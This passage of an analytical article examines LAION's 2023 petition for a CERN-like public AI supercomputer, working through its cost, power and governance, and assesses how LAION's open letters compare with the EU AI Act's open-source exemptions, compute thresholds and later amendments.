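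Inside one machine, a signal takes about 100 nanoseconds to hop between nodes. Light in a glass fibre takes about 4 milliseconds to cover the 800 kilometres from Jülich to Bologna, 40,000 times as long. Hahn cites an estimate that GPT-4 trained for several weeks on about 25,000 GPUs. If the work were split among five distant machines with 5,000 GPUs each, it would take at least ten times as long. Since 2023, this objection has weakened because researchers have developed methods that let distant machines exchange results much less often.

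Jitsev wanted to centralize only the hardware. Research groups anywhere could apply for time on it, as they did in the BigScience project, whose members trained the language model BLOOM on one French supercomputer.

Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, preferred several clusters the size of Leonardo, the Italian supercomputer in Bologna. He doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on one location, and he feared that one project could occupy the only machine for months. Jitsev's plan largely addresses the second concern, since 100,000 GPUs could handle four training runs of GPT-4's estimated size at once, but it doesn't address the first. Schölkopf's clusters would also have been more useful than the argument about distance suggests. Leonardo has almost 14,000 GPUs, so a GPT-4-sized run would be feasible on it alone, though it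 would take roughly twice as long as on 25,000 GPUs.

### Cost and power

Schuhmann gave several figures for the cost. He told devmio that a billion euros could probably build "a great open-source supercomputer", and he told Smith that governments would need to invest $1 billion to $5 billion. On Schuhmann's slides, 100,000 GPUs cost about $5 billion. But he told Hahn that 25,000 GPUs alone would cost around €2 billion, which implies a higher total:

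$$\frac{€2\ \text{billion}}{25{,}000} = €80{,}000 \text{ per GPU}, \qquad €80{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = €8\ \text{billion}$$

At that price, a billion euros buys 12,500 GPUs, half the number that OpenAI is supposed to have used for GPT-4.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a data centre of this size in Memphis, which reached the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates such figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, puts the data centre's capital cost at that point at $5.3 billion.

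| Basis of the estimate | Cost per GPU | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann's slides | $50,000 | $5 billion |
| Schuhmann's figure in Hahn | €80,000 | €8 billion |
| Colossus 1 in September 2024 | $53,000 | $5.3 billion |

The slides were therefore about right, but the low end of the range he gave Smith was far too low for the facility in the petition. None of these figures includes years of salaries and electricity.

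Colossus 1 also shows how much power the facility would need. Its computing hardware required 139 megawatts at that stage, or about 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is roughly double what the chip itself draws, because processors, memory and network equipment need power too. To account for cooling, Epoch AI by default multiplies this by 1.4 for operators other than the largest cloud companies, which gives about 195 megawatts. Running at that level all year would use 1.7 terawatt-hours, which would cost about €170 million at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

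Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in November 2026. The site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2. LAION's facility would have a capacity of 139 megawatts on the same measure, about 13% of New Carlisle's.

If governments had opened the facility within 18 months of the 2023 request, it would have matched the largest site in the world. Colossus 1 held that record in September 2024 with the same number of chips, 100,000. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months, reaching 760,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026. Schuhmann was right that governments "need to act quickly", but they would also have had to keep buying chips, because a single purchase of €5 billion or €8 billion would have kept the facility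 close in size to the largest sites for only a year or two.

### The comparison with CERN

CERN is a poor model for building an AI facility quickly. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started in 2008. A collider can remain the best in the world for decades, but AI chips are outdated within a few years.

CERN's strength is that its members settled how to vote and share costs in a treaty, which twelve European states signed in 1953. Each member state has one vote on the council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. LAION proposed no treaty, voting rule or division of costs. If its five addressees had shared the costs as CERN's members do, the US would have paid about €4 billion of the €8 billion, because its economy is about as large as the other four combined. Congress would be very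 unlikely to pay that for one vote in five, especially to give away technology that American companies sell.

The CERN convention also rules out work for military requirements and requires results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". LAION copied the openness but did not mention military use, although an army could download an open model as easily as anyone else. CERN's publication rule has been fairly easy to follow because physics results such as measurements of the Higgs boson are hard to misuse. A public AI laboratory would face much harder decisions about what to publish.

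### Signatures and delivery

openPetition recorded 3,627 signatures between 29 March and 28 June 2023. LAION had a community of about 20,000 people at the time, according to Hahn, so fewer than one in five signed even if every signature came from that community. The supporters included respected scientists, such as the physicist Surya Ganguli of Stanford, but also Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, and David Ha, head of strategy at Stability AI. Their companies stood to gain from free models trained at public expense.

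The openPetition page is inconsistent about whether the petition was submitted. Its timeline gives 1 June 2023 as the submission date, but according to a notice on the page, the petitioner did not submit it. The notice is probably right, because the date falls four weeks before the end of signing, and the page names no office that accepted the petition and shows no reply from any government. Hahn reports that a "petition" went to about nine members of the European Parliament on 28 April, but this was LAION's open letter on the AI Act.

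### What the EU planned instead

The idea of a CERN for AI predates LAION's proposal. In the Humboldt Foundation's *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, an interview by Scholl (2022), a professor in Aachen called for a European AI centre with its own large computers. The idea became official policy in July 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. She did not make open release a condition. In November 2025, the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, which connects existing researchers and computers rather than building a central laboratory.

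The International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, designed a much larger version. Its *CERN for AI* proposes €30–35 billion over three years, about four times the highest estimate for LAION's facility, with trustworthy AI as the core mission. Its *Building CERN for AI* suggests setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, an existing legal form for EU partnerships, with tiers of membership "protecting sensitive technology". This implies that some results would stay within the institution, a different answer to the question LAION left open. The EU has not adopted the design.

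The plan that has advanced furthest is for AI gigafactories. When von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, the Commission compared them to a CERN for AI and said that each would have about 100,000 advanced chips. LAION's petition gave the same number, but this is not evidence that the Commission took it from there, because the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list at the time also had 100,000 chips. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) provided the legal basis in January 2026 and allows a gigafactory to occupy one site or several, even in different countries.

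On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. The plan is closer to Schölkopf's several clusters than to Jitsev's single machine, though private companies will own most of the infrastructure. Open Future, which had welcomed LAION's petition, explains the funding in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Each site needs at least €4–5 billion, which private partners have to raise in advance. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time once the site is running, and the EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.

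Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the hoped-for funding at over €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and a further €4 billion depends on the next EU budget. Stan (2026) adds in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still be American.

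Gigafactories would give European researchers and start-ups the additional computing power LAION wanted, but there is little sign that they would meet its other conditions. Neither the regulation's definition of a gigafactory nor its list of gigafactory activities includes a duty to publish models or data. The tender describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and allows large foreign cloud companies to be anchor customers. Open Future points out that these may be the same companies the EU wants to depend on less. Companies that rent time in a gigafactory will presumably keep their models to themselves, since a secret model is usually worth more, whereas LAION's plan would have required companies to give away any model they trained on the public machine.

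Bidders originally had until 12 November, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. Companies often file such bids in the last few days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline may not mean they lacked interest. The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That is more than five years after LAION asked for its facility.

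## The open letters on the EU AI Act

By the spring of 2023, LAION's members thought the EU's AI Act might make it impractical to release models researchers trained on a public supercomputer. In that case, the supercomputer would have been of little use to LAION.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI mainly by use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, so its maker would have to manage the risks, document the software and arrange human oversight. A model like GPT-4 was hard to classify this way because the same model can rank applicants and write poems. Lawmakers added a category called "general purpose AI" for such systems and debated whether to class everything in it as high-risk.

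Hahn reports that the first draft of the Act exempted open-source software, but Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) correctly states that neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's version of December 2022 treated open-source AI as a separate case. Open Future expected the Parliament to exempt open-source components unless a provider used them in a prohibited or high-risk system, or in certain others, including systems that generate content. It also expected foundation models to get no exemption.

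Schuhmann told devmio he feared that a high-risk label would force anyone who trained or ran a service like ChatGPT to account for everything "meticulously" and work through long compliance checklists. Only big technology companies, he said, could manage that. He wanted rules for uses such as facial recognition, but he worried about the fixed costs of compliance. That worry was realistic for LAION, whose whole data budget would not have paid a specialised lawyer for long.

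### The letter of April 2023

LAION announced its first letter on 28 April 2023 in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*. In the letter, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION welcomed regulation but warned that "one size fits all" rules could make open foundation models impossible to develop in Europe. It gave four reasons for protecting these models, including safety through transparency.

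The first was competition, since small and medium-sized firms could build on open models instead of depending on a few large suppliers. But Schuhmann told Hahn that nobody could realistically expect to earn back the cost of training a foundation model, even by keeping it closed and charging for access. He thought start-ups should train open models with support from governments or large companies, and earn money from services and adaptations. His view limits the argument about competition, because small firms would compete in adapting models while the base models would still come from whoever could afford to give them away.

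LAION used "security" to mean that a company or public authority could adapt an open model without handing private data to a supplier. This is probably the most solid argument in the letter, because an organization that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need to send its data to anyone else.

The last was European sovereignty. LAION warned of a "point-of-no-return" after which Europe would only consume technology that others controlled. If a German hospital group wrote its discharge letters with an American model over the internet and the supplier withdrew the service, the group would have to find another, even if the servers were in Frankfurt. It could keep using a downloaded model, whether American or European, so this example supports open models in general more than European ones. But Europeans would have to train their own models to decide what the next generation can do.

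LAION made three recommendations to the Parliament:

1. Make it reasonably possible for open-source developers to comply, and "where appropriate" exempt open models from rules meant for closed models offered as a service.
2. Make the rules for foundation models proportional to their actual risk, and reconsider the vague definition of "general purpose AI".
3. Set up public supercomputing facilities, where researchers would also test the highest-risk systems in a secured environment.

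Two organisations supported the letter: ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies. Twenty-seven individuals also supported it, including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented an influential type of neural network, and Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for AI. A few had a direct interest in LAION's work, including Robin Rombach, who had co-developed Stable Diffusion with its data, and Jenia Jitsev, a LAION member whom the letter lists under his post at Jülich. Schuhmann's name does not appear, so he supported the letter only as part of LAION.

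The recipients were about nine of the European Parliament's 705 members at the time. Nine could be enough if they were the members negotiating the Act, but Hahn does not name them.

### Max Tegmark and "general purpose AI"

To explain the category that LAION disliked, Schuhmann told Hahn that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had pressed for strict regulation. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had published the call for a pause that March. He had spoken at a European Parliament hearing on the AI Act on 21 March 2022, and Hahn identifies him as the source of both the division between general-purpose and narrower AI and the proposal to class general-purpose AI as high-risk.

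The institute openly campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose AI and to put duties on its developers as well as on the companies that use it. But the term can't have originated at the hearing, because the Council's presidency had already used "general purpose AI systems" in a compromise text in November 2021. That text would have left most of these systems outside the Act. Tegmark may well have strengthened the case for strict rules.

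Who proposed the category also doesn't affect whether it is a good one. Jitsev raised a more useful objection when he told Hahn that researchers have no settled meaning for "general purpose AI", and that the draft definition would already cover much existing image-analysis and language software. If lawmakers had then classed the whole category as high-risk, the high-risk rules would have applied to many harmless programs.

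### The letter of September 2023

LAION announced a second letter on 21 September in *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023). The Parliament had adopted its position in June and was by then negotiating with the Council.

LAION's requests had changed since April, when it had accepted rules for foundation models if they matched the risk, along with controlled testing of the most dangerous systems. It now wanted regulation to focus "primarily on the actual applications" and to favour open-source models "distinctly" over closed ones. In a closing line it went further, asking for rules on the use of AI and "not on the regulation of AI Algorithms themselves". LAION no longer mentioned controlled testing or public supercomputers, and it did not explain why.

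It also argued that open models would save energy because developers would not have to train similar ones repeatedly. That is true only when a company uses an open model instead of training its own. LAION also saw a "moral imperative" to make models built from public data open. This would return some of the benefit to the public, though mostly to people who can program, and the people pictured in the data would have no more say than before.

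To encourage companies, LAION suggested that they release a base model openly and keep the rights to versions fine-tuned for particular industries. It did not specify what the EU should offer them in return.

Ten of the 27 people who had supported the April letter also supported this one, three of them as members of the ELLIS board. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company Meta, was a new supporter. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model two months earlier, so a law that favoured open models would have helped one of the largest technology companies as well as the volunteers. Schuhmann signed by name this time, as LAION's "organizational lead".

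### Can rules for applications be enough?

In its reply to the April letter, Open Future agreed that the law should protect open-source development but argued that foundation models carry risks "that cannot be fully addressed at the application level". Developers have to deal with those risks while they build the model. The objection applies even more to the September letter, in which LAION asked lawmakers to concentrate on applications.

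Suppose a developer trains an image generator on pornography and ordinary photographs of children, and a company builds a greeting-card app on it. A rule for applications can require the company to block sexual requests and check the pictures before customers see them, but it doesn't affect someone who downloads the weights and runs them without the app. The developer could have left the pornography out of the training data, which companies and users who get the model later cannot do.

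A hiring tool better supports LAION's position. Suppose a company uses an open language model to rank applicants, and the tool marks down people with gaps in their careers. Whether this happens depends on the company's instructions and on which CV details it gives the model. A regulator can test the finished tool, and it would make little sense to restrict the model for people who use it for translation. Open Future's claim still holds, because it wrote only that application rules cannot fully deal with the risks. The image generator is an example of that limit.

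### What the Act exempts

The EU published the final Act in July 2024. It distinguishes a model, such as a set of weights, from an AI system, such as a chatbot built on that model, and has separate open-source exemptions for each.

Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, practices that Article 5 prohibits, or systems subject to Article 50's transparency rules, such as chatbots and image generators.

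For general-purpose models, the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets four basic duties. Developers must:

- prepare technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) lifts the first two obligations for open models if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54(6) also exempts their developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. None of these exemptions apply to a model with "systemic risk".

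The Act includes much of what LAION asked for in April. General-purpose models are not automatically high-risk, the rules get stricter as risk rises, and open models are subject to fewer requirements than closed ones. The Act kept the term "general-purpose AI", but it measures such models partly by the computing power used to train them, which LAION had named as one factor in risk. LAION's September request for a law centred on applications failed, since the Act regulates the models directly.

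The exemption is in one respect looser than LAION's idea of open source. Article 53(2) does not require developers to release their training data or code, so a developer who keeps the data secret gets the same relief as one who publishes everything. The lawmakers knew that an open licence need not reveal much about the training data. They gave this as a reason for keeping a summary of that data compulsory, though a summary reveals far less than a searchable index like LAION-5B.

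Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these rules, a licence does not count as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a further licence above a certain number of users, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users. LAION restricts its video dataset to non-commercial research, and a model released on those terms would not qualify either.

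### Two open models compared

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

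A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. One with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

and is well above it. If their developers release both under a qualifying licence, the duties are as follows.

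| Duty | 7 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative, for developers based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies if the model is general-purpose | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies if the model is general-purpose | Applies |
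| Notification, risk testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Applies |

The smaller model may not even need the copyright policy or the summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The smaller model falls just below that threshold, though training on about 400 billion more tokens would put it above. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the April draft, which had set the threshold at $10^{22}$ and would have covered this model. The Commission can still treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. LAION's CLIP models don't generate language, images or video, so they don't meet the usual test.

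The larger model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. If that argument fails, the developer takes on duties, some of which suit an open release poorly. It must protect the model against theft, which makes sense before publication but not once anyone can download it. It must also track serious incidents, although it may not know who is running the model.

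If GPT-4's estimated 25,000 chips were all Nvidia A100s and ran for eight weeks at 40% of their top speed, they performed about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the threshold. Open models on this scale, which LAION's petition wanted a public laboratory to build, would therefore have lost the exemption, while the small models that volunteers can afford mostly keep it. Firms that fine-tune an open model are even less likely to be affected, because the Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

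### Amendments and enforcement

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left the open-source exemptions for systems and models unchanged but postponed most duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As a result, the rules for models are in force but most of those for risky applications are not yet, which is the reverse of what LAION requested in September.

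The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover systems made for that purpose, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without major technical changes. They also apply to systems released under an open licence, because Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems. The Parliament and Council list "data cleaning" and "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, both of which take place while developers build a model. This is close to what Open Future had argued three years earlier.

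The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

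On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he was answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could comply by switching off a model on its own servers, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

### Did the letters change the law?

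Lawmakers moved towards LAION's position on foundation models. In May 2023 Open Future expected the Parliament to deny foundation models any open-source exemption, but the final Act gave them a partial one. The letters may have helped, but others were pushing in the same direction. Hahn reported signs of a rethink in Brussels at the time of the April letter, and that autumn the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which had votes in the Council, opposed binding rules for foundation models.

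LAION had less influence on the exemption for open-source systems. Four days after the April letter, Open Future described a similar exemption when outlining the position it expected the Parliament to take. The political groups had reached their agreement before LAION published anything, so the letter came too late to have introduced the idea.

Neither LAION nor Hahn reports that any of the nine recipients proposed an amendment in LAION's words, or that a member said the letter had changed their mind, either of which would be better evidence.
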